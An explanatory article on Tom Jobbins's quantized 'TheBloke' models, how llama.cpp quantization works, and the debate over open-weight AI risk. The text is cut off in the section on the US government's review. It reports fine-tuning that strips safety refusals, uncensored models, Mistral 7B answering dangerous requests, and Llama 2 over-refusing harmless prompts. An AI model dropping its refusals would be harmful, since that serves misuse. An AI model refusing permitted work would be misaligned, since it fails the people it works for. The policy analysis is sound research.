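# TheBloke's quantized models and the debate over open-weight AI risk

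## What TheBloke published and how quantization puts a model on a home computer

TheBloke is the account of Tom Jobbins on Hugging Face, a website where people publish AI models for others to download. In 2023 and January 2024, Jobbins published compressed copies of thousands of other people's language models, small enough to run on a home computer. Some of the originals came from companies, such as Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral AI, but many more were hobbyists' adaptations of existing models. The copies appeared during a dispute over whether companies should release such models. Critics argued that cheap local use would make misuse easier and leave no way to withdraw a dangerous model. Defenders answered that releasing models gave more people access to the technology and let independent researchers study it. Both sides mostly argued about local models in general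 and seldom mentioned TheBloke by name.

A language model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. OpenAI keeps the weights behind ChatGPT on servers it controls, so users send text and receive text back but never get a copy of the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence and even if its training data is secret. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine, which is called local inference, and the developer then doesn't see the questions or answers.

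Most of this exchange happens on Hugging Face, which *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes as the main global platform for open-weight models since 2019. A crawl for *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026. Each repository is a folder of files introduced by a descriptive page called a model card.

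The usual obstacle to running a model on a home computer is memory. Developers commonly publish each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs 14 GB for the weights alone, and one with 70 billion needs 140 GB. In 2023, an ordinary laptop had 8 or 16 GB of memory, and consumer graphics cards had at most 24 GB.

### How quantization works

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. One of the simplest schemes is Q4_0, a 4-bit format used by llama.cpp, a free program for running models locally. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes how the program divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one scale and 32 integers for each block. The integers range from −8 to 7, the sixteen values that four bits can represent.

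Take a block in which the weight furthest from zero is −0.160. Dividing 0.160 by 8 gives a scale of 0.020. The program divides every weight in the block by 0.020, rounds the result to the nearest integer and stores the integer. When the model runs, the program multiplies the integer by 0.020 again and uses the result in place of the original weight. For five of the 32 weights the sums might look like this:

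| Original weight | Divided by 0.020 | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.160 | −8.00 | −8 | −0.160 | 0.000 |
| 0.113 | 5.65 | 6 | 0.120 | +0.007 |
| −0.047 | −2.35 | −2 | −0.040 | +0.007 |
| 0.031 | 1.55 | 2 | 0.040 | +0.009 |
| 0.006 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.000 | −0.006 |

The error is at most half the scale, or 0.010 here, except for weights above 0.150. The program has to reduce those to 0.140 because the largest available integer is 7.

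The 32 integers take 128 bits and the scale takes another 16. That makes 144 bits for 32 weights, or 4.5 bits each. At that rate, 7 billion weights take 3.9 GB and 70 billion take 39.4 GB. Jobbins's Q4_0 copy of the smallest Llama 2 model is 3.83 GB and his copy of the largest is 38.87 GB. Both are slightly smaller than the estimates because the models have slightly fewer weights than their names suggest.

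One unusually large weight can make the other weights in its block less accurate. If the largest weight in the example were −0.800, the scale would rise to 0.100, and both 0.031 and −0.047 would round to zero. Small blocks limit this error to fewer weights, which is why Kurt finds that finer grouping often improves quality at the same number of bits. Kurt also gives a rule of thumb for how adding bits reduces error. If rounding errors are spread evenly across one step of the integer grid, their variance is the step squared, divided by twelve. One more bit halves the step, so it cuts the variance to about a quarter.

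Later llama.cpp formats use their bits more efficiently. Q4_1 adds a second 16-bit number to each block, its minimum, so that the sixteen levels can cover a range of weights that isn't centered on zero. This raises the size to 5 bits per weight. The "K-quants" provide the same benefit with fewer bits. They group eight blocks of 32 weights into a super-block of 256 and store the eight scales and eight minimums in 6 bits each, plus two 16-bit numbers for the whole super-block. The total is 1,024 + 96 + 32 = 1,152 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight, the same as Q4_0. Some variants use slightly more bits where errors do the most harm. Q4_K_M keeps half of the matrices in two sensitive parts of the network at about 6 bits per weight, which brings the largest model's file to 41.38 GB, according to the card on Hugging Face's *Llama 2 70B* page.

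All of these formats round each weight without regard to the others. GPTQ and AWQ, two quantization methods used mainly on graphics cards, also account for the inputs that the weights will multiply. Elias Frantar and colleagues published GPTQ in 2022. The method runs a small sample of text through the model to record typical inputs to each layer, then rounds the layer's weights in sequence. After each rounding, it adjusts the remaining weights to keep the layer's output close to the original. Suppose that two weights from the table, 0.113 and −0.047, always multiply equal inputs, so that only their sum of 0.066 matters. Plain rounding gives 0.120 and −0.040, whose sum of 0.080 is 0.014 too high. GPTQ would round the first to 0.120 and subtract the excess of 0.007 from the second, giving −0.054, which rounds to −0.060. The sum is then 0.060, which is 0.006 too low.

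AWQ, by Ji Lin and colleagues, relies on the observation that a small share of the weights matters far more than the rest because those weights multiply large inputs. It enlarges these weights before rounding and shrinks their inputs by the same factor, which keeps the product the same but makes the rounding error proportionally smaller. For example, doubling 0.031 gives 0.062, which rounds to 0.060 on the same grid. With the input halved, this acts as a weight of 0.030, so the error drops from 0.009 to 0.001.

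Besides the model file, memory has to hold the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the conversation so far. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the cache's size as the number of simultaneous conversations × tokens × layers × the width of a layer × bytes per number × 2. For Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers of width 4,096, one conversation at the full length of 4,096 tokens takes about 2.1 GB. The 70-billion-parameter model would need about 10.7 GB by the same formula, but it shares cached results among groups of eight components and so needs only about 1.3 GB. On his cards for both models, Jobbins simply adds 2.5 GB to the size of each file, which gives 6.33 GB of memory for the small model in Q4_0 and 41.37 GB for the large one. The small model therefore fits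 on a laptop with 8 GB if little else is running, while the large one needs a well-equipped desktop.

A home user needs less memory for the cache than a company serving many people at once. Ma and colleagues calculate that a 30-billion-weight model serving 128 conversations at once needs 180 GB for the cache and only 60 GB for its weights. With a single conversation, the weights take up most of the memory, so shrinking them solves most of the problem.

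llama.cpp turned these savings into something that people without specialist hardware could use. Georgi Gerganov released the program in March 2023, shortly after Meta released the first LLaMA models. Meta's own code required Nvidia graphics hardware. Gerganov's stated aim was to run the model at 4 bits on a MacBook, and his notes added that he had "hacked" it together in an evening. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalls running the 7-billion model on a laptop that month and moving up to the 13-billion one the next morning. llama.cpp can split a model between main memory and a graphics card, so a machine whose card is too small can still run the model more slowly.

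GGUF is the file format that the llama.cpp team introduced on 21 August 2023 to replace GGML. A GGUF file holds the quantized weights and the information a program needs to use them, such as how to split text into tokens, so a user often needs to download only one file. llama.cpp can also map the file directly into memory instead of making a second copy.

### What 4 bits cost in quality

Kurt measured the loss from quantization on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, by converting one 16-bit original into thirteen llama.cpp formats and giving every version the same tests. Five benchmarks covered school mathematics, common sense, following instructions, general knowledge and truthfulness. Kurt also measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

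| Format | Reduction in file size | Average of five benchmarks | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | 69.47 | 77.63 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 46.9% | 69.41 | 77.48 | 7.33 |
| Q5_K_M (5-bit) | 64.4% | 69.36 | 78.54 | 7.40 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 69.4% | 69.15 | 77.41 | 7.56 |
| Q4_0 (4-bit) | 71.0% | 67.98 | 75.66 | 7.74 |
| Q3_K_M (3-bit) | 75.0% | 68.07 | 73.16 | 7.96 |
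| Q3_K_S (3-bit) | 77.2% | 65.49 | 68.31 | 8.96 |

The better 4-bit format scored a third of a point lower on average and cut the file size by more than two thirds. That loss is too small to distinguish from chance, since two of the 5-bit formats scored slightly above the original and Kurt warns against treating such small gains as real. The older 4-bit format, Q4_0, lost a point and a half. Losses became obvious at 3 bits, where the smallest format lost more than nine points in mathematics. Smaller files also ran faster because the processor fetches less data for each token. On Kurt's 96-core server, without a graphics card, the original produced 2.83 tokens a second and a 4-bit K-quant produced 4.65.

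These results are for one fairly small model on standard English tests, and Kurt notes earlier work in which aggressive compression particularly harmed long chains of reasoning. Kurt also did not test whether a quantized copy still refuses dangerous requests. But the finding that matters for the dispute, that a good 4-bit copy run at home has nearly all of the original model's ordinary ability, is fairly secure.

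### The catalogue

Jobbins contributed by converting models in bulk and explaining the results. TheBloke's *llama 2 7b GGUF* offered twelve versions of a single model, from a 2.83 GB file with "significant quality loss" to a 7.16 GB file at 8 bits, and linked to separate repositories with GPTQ and AWQ versions. A table gave each file's size, memory requirement and a short verdict, with the 4-bit Q4_K_M labelled "recommended". The page also listed nine programs and libraries that could open the files and included commands to copy. The verdicts were rough. Jobbins listed Q4_0 as having "very high quality loss" and suggested the 3-bit Q3_K_M instead, but in Kurt's later tests of a newer model the two had almost the same average, and Q4_0 was better at mathematics.

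In *Which Quantization Method is Right for You?*, a guide to GPTQ, GGUF and AWQ, Grootendorst compared the preceding year of model releases to the Wild West and blamed it for the number of competing standards. TheBloke's variety of files addressed the resulting confusion, because users who knew only what hardware they owned could find a suitable file in one account.

He also published quickly. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, and on 29 July his copy of the 13-billion-parameter chat version ranked ninth on a Hugging Face list of trending models, behind eight from Meta and Stability AI, an image-generation company. His first copies of the 70-billion-parameter model came out before most people could use them. According to the model card, only the latest build of llama.cpp would open the files, it could not yet use Nvidia graphics cards for them, and no popular program with a graphical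 interface supported them. Two of the thirteen files exceeded Hugging Face's 50 GB upload limit, so he split each into parts and included instructions for joining them. When GGUF replaced GGML a month later, he reissued Llama 2 in the new format.

Another volunteer, who publishes as maddes8cht, described him in September 2023 as "the unofficial go-to resource for downloading quantized models". maddes8cht wrote that no one else offered a complete set of variants for every model, and that the documentation was as valuable as the files. But demand had begun to exceed what one person could handle, and waits for particular requests had grown. Jobbins concentrated on Llama and its descendants, so models under freer licences, such as Falcon, were seldom quantized. maddes8cht began quantizing those models and found the work "tedious".

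Quantizing a model was more tedious than difficult. llama.cpp does it with a single command, which anyone who could download the original could have run. A ready-made copy saved people the 140 GB download of a large model, the disk space to hold it and the time to learn the tools. It could also save them a registration step. Meta asked people to accept its licence before it gave them Llama 2, but *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of modified models on Hugging Face, points out that third-party copies do not necessarily require a login. Jobbins also quantized uncensored models, which are versions of open-weight models whose trained refusals someone has weakened or removed.

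The total size of TheBloke's catalogue is uncertain. Metaverse Imagen's *'TheBloke' at Huggingface?*, an undated third-party page, gives a figure of 3,821 models. This presumably counts repositories, and one original model often had separate GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ repositories, so the number of different models would be well below that. A grant from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supported his work. His profile and Llama 2 cards contain no statement on AI risk apart from Meta's safety notes, which he reproduced.

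### After January 2024

TheBloke's newest uploads on his Hugging Face profile date from 31 January 2024, and he gives no reason there for stopping. They include three versions of CapybaraHermes, a hobbyist adaptation of Mistral 7B. An early copy of his *Recent models* list shows 25,800 downloads in the preceding month for the GPTQ version and 13,200 for the GGUF version. By 2026 the monthly figures had fallen to 47 for GPTQ and about 1,140 for GGUF.

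In September 2026, TheBloke's GGUF copy of Llama 2 7B still showed 16,993 downloads for the preceding month, more than three years after Meta released the model. Those downloads may not represent thousands of people, since Longpre and colleagues found that automated software accounts for much of the downloading of old models. There is other evidence of continued interest in his files. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Real-Time Vietnamese-English Translation on iOS using Edge AI* (2025), a paper on offline translation, recommends his copies of a very small model for use on phones.

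Other volunteers took over his role. The best known are the accounts bartowski and mradermacher. In September 2025, bartowski's Hugging Face profile listed 8,204 followers, a position as official model curator for LM Studio, a popular program for running models locally, and two new models published within the previous eight hours. Both accounts were still packaging new releases in 2026, including bartowski's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF* and mradermacher's *Qwable v2 GGUF*. In the latter, mradermacher advises anyone unsure how to use the files to read one of TheBloke's model cards. Both accounts also publish "imatrix" files. To make these, they first run sample text through the model to estimate which weights matter most, an idea close to AWQ's.

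The use of quantized models grew after Jobbins stopped publishing them. In a sample of the most popular models of every kind, including image generators and text classifiers, Longpre and colleagues found that quantized models accounted for 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. LM Studio's community account had 16.4% of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025, a larger share than any other publisher, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek. No single person now holds the position that Jobbins held. An audit in *EvoCache* (2026) covered the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on 22 August 2026. Of the 100 most popular models among them, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers, and the median was three. When two publishers offered the same model in the same format, they had no large file in common in 98.1% of cases.

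Developers have started to quantize their own models. *PRISM* (2026), a study of how far altered models drift from their originals, needed GGUF files for seven models. Three came from bartowski, two from mradermacher, one from another repackager, and the seventh from Qwen, the Alibaba team that trained it. A Hugging Face listing includes a 4-bit version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's small model for screening unsafe text. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, they run at 4 bits by default, so home users do not have to wait for a volunteer to shrink them.

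## The case that local models make open release more dangerous

Critics of open release argued that a company that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model for good. In its strongest form, the argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who has the weights can change them.
2. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can weaken or remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model.
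3. Quantization lets the altered model run on an ordinary computer.
4. Nobody except the user can see what the model does there.
5. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can't take it back.

A developer deciding whether to publish a model should therefore consider what other people could turn it into, as well as how it behaves at release. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made this case at length in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023).

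Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them* describes how researchers used fine-tuning to override many of the safety features of Llama 2 Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of $0.20 for the OpenAI model. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo private, so the problem isn't unique to open models. But a company that sells fine-tuning as a service can inspect the examples its customers submit, as Seger and colleagues point out. No provider can do this when someone fine-tunes a model on their own machine.

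Only the third step depends on quantization, and even there its effect is limited. Seger and colleagues estimated that a 750-word prompt to the full-size 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 cost between 0.2 and 6 cents, using two data-center graphics cards rented at about $2 an hour each. Training the model had cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. Anyone willing to rent hardware could therefore already run a large model cheaply. A 4-bit copy removed the need for a rental company, which would have had the customer's payment details and could have closed the account. Quantization mattered even less for small models, since a 7-billion-parameter model fits on a 24 GB gaming card without compression.

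Home computers are also slow, which limits anyone who wants to flood social media with text. But Seger and colleagues note that other kinds of misuse, such as finding a single weakness in critical infrastructure, may need only a few runs.

The other steps of the argument apply to any open release, though quantization can increase the risks they describe. It lets people use a model unobserved on more machines. It also creates more copies, which remain available even if someone removes the originals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 8,164 compressed versions of 3,471 altered models.

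Supporters of open-source software usually answered such worries by arguing that publication helps people fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Seger and colleagues accepted this for most software but doubted that it would hold for powerful AI models. Programmers can usually fix a software bug completely and send out the fix as an automatic update. Flaws in a model are harder to locate, and the fixes are often partial. Users also have less reason to install them, because a safety update often removes something the old version could do. Publishing one model can even expose others. Researchers had used the weights of Llama 2 and another open model to develop attacks that also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

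Seger and colleagues called their conclusion about attack and defense tentative. They also wrote that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks, and they recommended withholding the weights of some of the more capable models they expected soon. The five steps show that a developer loses control of a published model, but how much harm follows depends on what the model adds to the tools people already have.

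### Uncensored models

People who carried out the second step often published the result as an "uncensored" model. Eric Hartford explained in *Uncensored Models* why hobbyists wanted them. Many open models of the time had been trained to converse on questions and answers generated by ChatGPT. The answers included refusals, so the new models learned when and how to refuse. Hartford objected that models built by other people were inheriting the outlook of a single American company. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*, he argued that every political and religious group deserves its own model.

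The models are less uncensored than their name suggests. On one of his Hugging Face model cards, Hartford wrote that no version of LLaMA is "truly uncensored", because the original has values of its own, and that his version would only be "more compliant". He told users that they were responsible for what they did with it, as they would be with a knife or a car.

Plenty of the demand for uncensored models was harmless. In *Run Llama 2 on your own Mac using LLM and Homebrew* (August 2023), Willison asked the standard chat version of Llama 2 for a joke about a llama and got a lecture on being respectful to animals. He then tried TheBloke's copy of an uncensored model and asked it for a cocktail recipe involving a mango.

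### Harris on Llama 2

In December 2023, David Evan Harris applied the misuse argument to Llama 2 in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*. Harris, a former Meta employee who taught at Berkeley, used "unsecured" for any model with published weights. He wanted the European Union, which was then negotiating its AI Act, to reject proposed exemptions for such models.

In Harris's main example, one of his students installed "Llama 2 Uncensored" in 15 minutes on a MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory and asked it about bombs and mass killing. The answers were "compelling, if not fully coherent". The example is good evidence that the software was easy to install, but weaker evidence of danger, because Harris doesn't report whether the answers were correct or went beyond what a web search would have found.

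The student may well have used a quantized copy. Ollama's *llama2-uncensored* page offers a 5.1 GB copy, and Jobbins uploaded TheBloke's *llama2_7b_chat_uncensored-GGML* (2023) on 21 July, three days after Meta released Llama 2. But a laptop with 32 GB of memory could also have held the full 14 GB copy of the 7-billion-parameter version.

Harris listed nine reasons why people with bad intentions would prefer unsecured models. Two reasons, that nobody can monitor users and that no company can cap how much they produce, depend mainly on users having their own hardware. Most of the others apply to published weights wherever they run. For example, people can train a model for abuse or use it to strip watermarks from AI-generated content. They can also keep using a version its developer regrets releasing. Harris's example of training for abuse was GPT-4chan, which its creator trained to imitate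 an internet forum known for hate speech. Hugging Face removed it after more than 1,500 downloads, but people could still find it elsewhere.

Harris proposed a pause on new releases, legal liability for foreseeable misuse, and compulsory registration of higher-risk models. He suggested that a model count as higher-risk if it met any one of several tests, including having more than 10 billion parameters or costing more than $100,000 to train. The smallest Llama 2 model is below the first limit but above the second. The page with Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* lists 184,320 hours of graphics-card time for that model, which would cost between $184,000 and $369,000 at the $1 to $2 an hour that Seger and colleagues assumed. Quantization changes neither the parameter count nor the training cost, so a compressed copy would fall under the same rules as its original. Harris also wanted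 to ban the distribution of unregistered models above the threshold, which would have affected people who repackage models as well as the companies that train them.

### The Llama 2 licence form

Meta controlled public access to Llama 2 in one way, by requiring people to provide contact details and accept the licence before downloading the model from its Hugging Face page. *Meta and Microsoft Release Llama 2 as Open Source* (McKeag, 2023), a guide from the cloud company Runpod, described the process six days after the release. Meta confirmed McKeag's first request within a few minutes, and a second one on Hugging Face took about 12 hours. The guide also told readers who would "rather not give Meta your information" that they could download a quantized copy from TheBloke instead.

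That alternative had existed since Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, when the upload history of TheBloke's *Llama-2-7B-Chat-GGML* (2023) begins. Two weeks later, Willison published a single command that downloaded a file from this repository to a Mac without a form or login. The card for TheBloke's GGUF copy of the base model still includes Meta's instruction to accept the licence before requesting access, well below a set of working download commands.

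Jobbins does not seem to have broken Meta's rules by doing this. The licence allows people to redistribute the model, including in modified form, as long as they pass on the agreement and a short notice. TheBloke's repository lists both, along with Meta's acceptable use policy. People who downloaded TheBloke's copy did not have to identify themselves to Meta, but they were still bound by the licence, because anyone who uses the files agrees to its terms. Redistributors could add a form of their own, and at least one third-party copy on Hugging Face had one, with a warning that requests would take one to two days.

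People didn't need quantization to get around the form either. Mirage Studio published a full-size copy, *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf*, and used its model card to invite people to download it if their request for the official version had been denied.

A request form can control access only if everyone approved keeps the files private, and Meta's licence expressly allowed sharing. Stricter terms might not have helped much. Meta had limited the first LLaMA to approved researchers, and the weights leaked a week later. Seger and colleagues observed that licence breaches are hard to trace and that someone planning serious harm won't worry about committing one. For the most capable models, they preferred alternatives such as releasing them in stages and giving access to selected researchers and auditors, often through the developer's own servers.

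### Mistral 7B

In late September 2023, Mistral AI released its first model without requiring users to fill out a form. On Twitter, it posted a magnet link, which file-sharing software uses to find a file on the computers of people who already have it. There is no central server to shut down, so anyone with the link can download the file as long as one person keeps sharing it. Mistral released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what the model is used for.

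Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled 178 questions with the model's answers and posted about the results. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* combined his list with the outlet's own tests. The model gave instructions for violence and for making drugs, and it argued in favor of racial discrimination. It was also inconsistent, refusing a question about domestic violence but answering one about attacking a stranger.

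The word "undeletable" was accurate, but it described a difference of degree. Meta could not have recalled Llama 2 either, although it could have asked Hugging Face to take copies down, whereas a torrent has no such company to ask.

Röttger's complaint was narrower than the headline. He told 404 Media that his biggest issue was Mistral's silence about safety. The company had published no safety tests and had not disclosed that the model was unmoderated, even though it presented the model as an alternative to Llama 2. After he posted his findings, Mistral added a notice to its release page and Hugging Face saying that the chat version "does not have any moderation mechanism". The notice addressed the lack of disclosure but could not change copies already downloaded.

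Jack Clark covered the release in *Import AI 342* under the heading "Zero safety attempts". Clark co-founded Anthropic, which keeps its models' weights private. He thought the torrent link emphasized that "literally anyone" could download the model. But he also passed on reports that the model was more helpful than Llama 2, and acknowledged that this made safety work look "more like a tax than a benefit". Neither Clark nor 404 Media mentioned quantization. They objected to the missing safeguards and the irreversible release, and both objections would have applied even if the model had run only in data centers.

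In November, a more systematic test, *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* (Vidgen, Scherrer, Röttger and colleagues, 2023), put 100 plainly dangerous requests to 15 models and had three trained annotators judge every answer. Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to 49 of the requests. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 gave none, and GPT-4 gave one. An open-weight model could thus refuse as reliably as a closed one when its developer released it, but critics argued that other people could then undo the refusals.

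Mistral 7B's unsafe answers fell sharply, to 10, when Vidgen and colleagues placed Mistral's own safety instructions before each request. Mistral's researchers Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues reported in *Mistral 7B* that the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in their set when given these instructions. The difference may come from the choice of prompts. The instructions only constrain people who can't edit them, such as customers using a company's chatbot. Someone running the model at home can leave them out.

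Llama 2's caution led it to refuse harmless requests too. Röttger also worked on *XSTest* (2023), a set of 250 safe prompts that a model should answer, and Llama 2 stood out for refusing them. Jiang and colleagues gave an example in which Llama 2, under its own safety instructions, would not explain how to "kill a linux process", which means stopping a program.

Arthur Mensch, one of Mistral's founders, defended the release a week later. "It was not a mistake," he said in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). Mensch compared a model to a programming language, which people can also use to write malware, and said that the people who build applications with it are responsible for safety. He added that companies like Mistral should supply the tools for this, and Mistral later launched a moderation service (*Mistral Moderation API*, 2024). But its models were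 still unusually easy to persuade to drop their refusals, according to *Hannibal Mistral* (2026), which compared them with other developers' models of similar size.

Mensch's division of responsibility makes sense when a company builds a product for customers, but not when someone runs a model locally. A person who opens a quantized copy in llama.cpp is both the application maker and the user. If that person wants no safeguards, nobody else can add them.

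Mistral also argued that openness improves safety. Its *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) called open models "precious safeguards" against misuse, because public institutions and private companies could use them to audit AI systems for flaws and detect abuse. Röttger's test was an outside audit, and it led Mistral to change its public description of the model. But he only had to ask the model questions, which he could also have done through a hosted service.

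The claim about detecting abuse has some support when the task is screening text. Jiang and colleagues asked Mistral 7B to sort a mixed set of ordinary and adversarial prompts. It approved 95.6% of the acceptable prompts, and 99.4% of the prompts it approved were acceptable. A website could use a filter like this on its users' posts, but the filter would not reveal what someone was doing with a private copy of a model on a laptop.

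## The case that local models spread access and help research

A developer can't see what people do with a model that runs on their own laptops. Critics of open release saw this as a danger, but it was also one of the main attractions of local models. A doctor could summarize a patient's notes without sending them to another company. A programmer could keep the same version of a model for years, whereas companies that host models often change or retire them. After buying the hardware, users paid only for electricity. Defenders also argued that outside researchers need the weights to examine a model closely, and that publishing them stops a few companies from controlling an important technology.

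Of these benefits, quantization helps most with privacy and cost, because someone whose computer can't run the original model would otherwise have to rent a more powerful one and trust the rental company with their data. It helps least with scrutiny, since researchers could already download the original weights.

### Howard and Mensch on regulation

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made the argument about power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), eight days before Meta released Llama 2. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

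Howard argued that a language model, like a computer or a pen, has no fixed purpose, so its developer can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A regulator who insists on that guarantee must keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People with full access can still modify the model and use it to build better ones, so their lead grows. If AI becomes very powerful, everyone who wants power will try to get full access. Governments and large companies could train their own models for about $100 million, and criminals could steal one or bribe an employee. He concluded that licensing would keep the technology from the public but not from the people most likely to abuse it.

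He also doubted that governments could enforce limits on training. The chips that train models also run computer games, and gamers owned more computing power than the AI industry did. Volunteers could pool their machines over the internet, and stopping them would mean monitoring personal computers.

Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use models. They could hold people liable for harm, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure equipment such as DNA printers. He expected wide access to make society safer overall because "most people are not Bad Guys" and many experts could work on defenses.

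Arthur Mensch of Mistral took the same position in November 2023, when the European Union was considering rules for the models themselves. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote in a statement that Willison (2023) reposted. He compared models to programming languages and argued that governments ban malware and strengthen networks but do not regulate the languages.

Both men distinguished developing a model from using it, but the dispute over open weights is about publication, which comes between the two. Rules on use work best when the authorities can find the user and the harm is small enough to punish afterward. Most fraud meets those conditions, but a rare catastrophe caused by someone working in private does not. Howard relied on protecting the likely targets of such a catastrophe in advance, so his case depends on defenders moving faster than attackers, which Seger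 and colleagues doubted.

### The Andreessen Horowitz grants

In August 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz began funding the volunteers who made local models usable, and took no stake in return. In *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*, Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) announced grants for developers who lacked the money to finish or maintain their projects. They praised work that included "removing censorship from LLM outputs" and "optimizing models for low-powered machines".

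In *Import AI 339*, Clark listed what the eight initial grantees were working on. One was quantizing models to run locally, another was fine-tuning uncensored models, and a third was building a web interface for local models. Others were developing software to run models faster and to generate training data. Clark didn't name the grantees, but the one quantizing models was almost certainly Jobbins, since the firm supported his work and the description fits it. A home user could combine the first three projects by downloading a quantized copy of an uncensored model and opening it in the web interface.

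Clark saw the grants as a move in a "culture war" over whether to make AI safe through central control or by spreading models and tools widely. He wrote that Andreessen Horowitz had joined the side favoring wide access, and that the grants would help the firm present itself as a friend of the "little guy".

A reporter at 404 Media ran one of the funded models, Eric Hartford's Dolphin, on a local machine through oobabooga, a chat interface that the firm was also funding. ChatGPT refused to answer questions about suicide and about persecuting a minority. Dolphin first gave a warning and a hotline number for the suicide question and objected to the one about persecution, then answered both when the reporter insisted. But it rejected the premise of a question about race and intelligence, a premise that an older uncensored model by Hartford had partly accepted.

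404 Media criticized an influential investor for backing such models when nobody knew what would happen once anyone could use them. The test showed that Dolphin was more willing to answer than ChatGPT, but not that it offered anything a web search wouldn't. The article mentioned neither Jobbins nor quantization. It did acknowledge that outsiders can't properly check a closed model for bias.

Hartford replied that the information was already in the base model. He said he didn't oppose alignment, meaning training a model to follow particular values, but believed it belonged "in the hands of the service providers", so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could each set their own rules. Hartford said the firm had paid for the computing power to train Dolphin but had no control over the project, apart from deciding whether he should thank it publicly. The firm also planned a dinner for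 grantees, hoping to spark ideas for startups.

Hartford's answer has the same limit as Mensch's defense of Mistral 7B, because on a home computer the user is also the service provider. Hartford accepted this, and had written in May, "It's my computer, it should do what I want."

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to make such disputes easier to settle. The 25 authors came mostly from universities and nonprofits, but they included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in open release. They identified five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones:

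- More people can get access to them.
- Users can modify them more freely, for example by quantizing or fine-tuning them.
- Users can run and adapt them on their own hardware.
- The developer can't withdraw them once people have copies.
- The developer can't easily monitor or moderate their use.

Both sides could cite the same properties of local models. Running a model locally lets a hospital keep its records on site, but it also prevents the developer from seeing what a scammer does with the model. A model that nobody can withdraw may stay dangerous for years, though it also lets scientists repeat old experiments on the same model. Kapoor and colleagues noted that companies had made this difficult by regularly retiring closed models.

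To decide which effect matters more, one has to know the marginal risk of open models, which is the risk they add beyond what closed models, web search and other existing tools already create. To estimate it, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that researchers first describe the threat, along with the risk and defenses that exist without open models. Researchers would then look for evidence of what open models add, consider how easily defenses could adapt, and state their assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a model that gives accurate facts about a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

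Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk of open models differed by type of misuse. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They assumed that defenders would keep their advantage as models improved. But the group found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without consent. Users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, which took much less skill than using Photoshop. Many of these models ran on an iPhone or MacBook, and they concluded that preventing the models' spread was generally not feasible.

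Kapoor and colleagues also assessed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. One of the six was the paper by Seger and colleagues. They found that its discussion of cyberattacks neither established the existing level of risk nor gave evidence of how much open models added. They stressed that such a gap doesn't make a study wrong. It also doesn't show that a release is safe, because open models could add risk that a study hasn't demonstrated.

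The same test applies to TheBloke's files, with the published original as the baseline. On the risk side, a compressed copy mainly helped people who wanted to avoid using a hardware rental company. Similarly, the files helped students without graphics cards a lot but added little for universities that had their own.

The claim about concentration of power looks weaker on this test. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, and doubted that open models would reduce a few companies' control over computing and specialized chips. Quantization made models cheaper to use, but Jobbins still depended on companies like Meta and Mistral to train them. Howard noted that the best open models of July 2023 fell short of GPT-4, so home users lacked the access he thought would matter most.

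### The US government's review

In October 2023, an executive order by President Biden called for a government report on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for public comments and received 332. It also held two public events and reviewed existing research. Most of that research covered models already released and couldn't show what later models would add.

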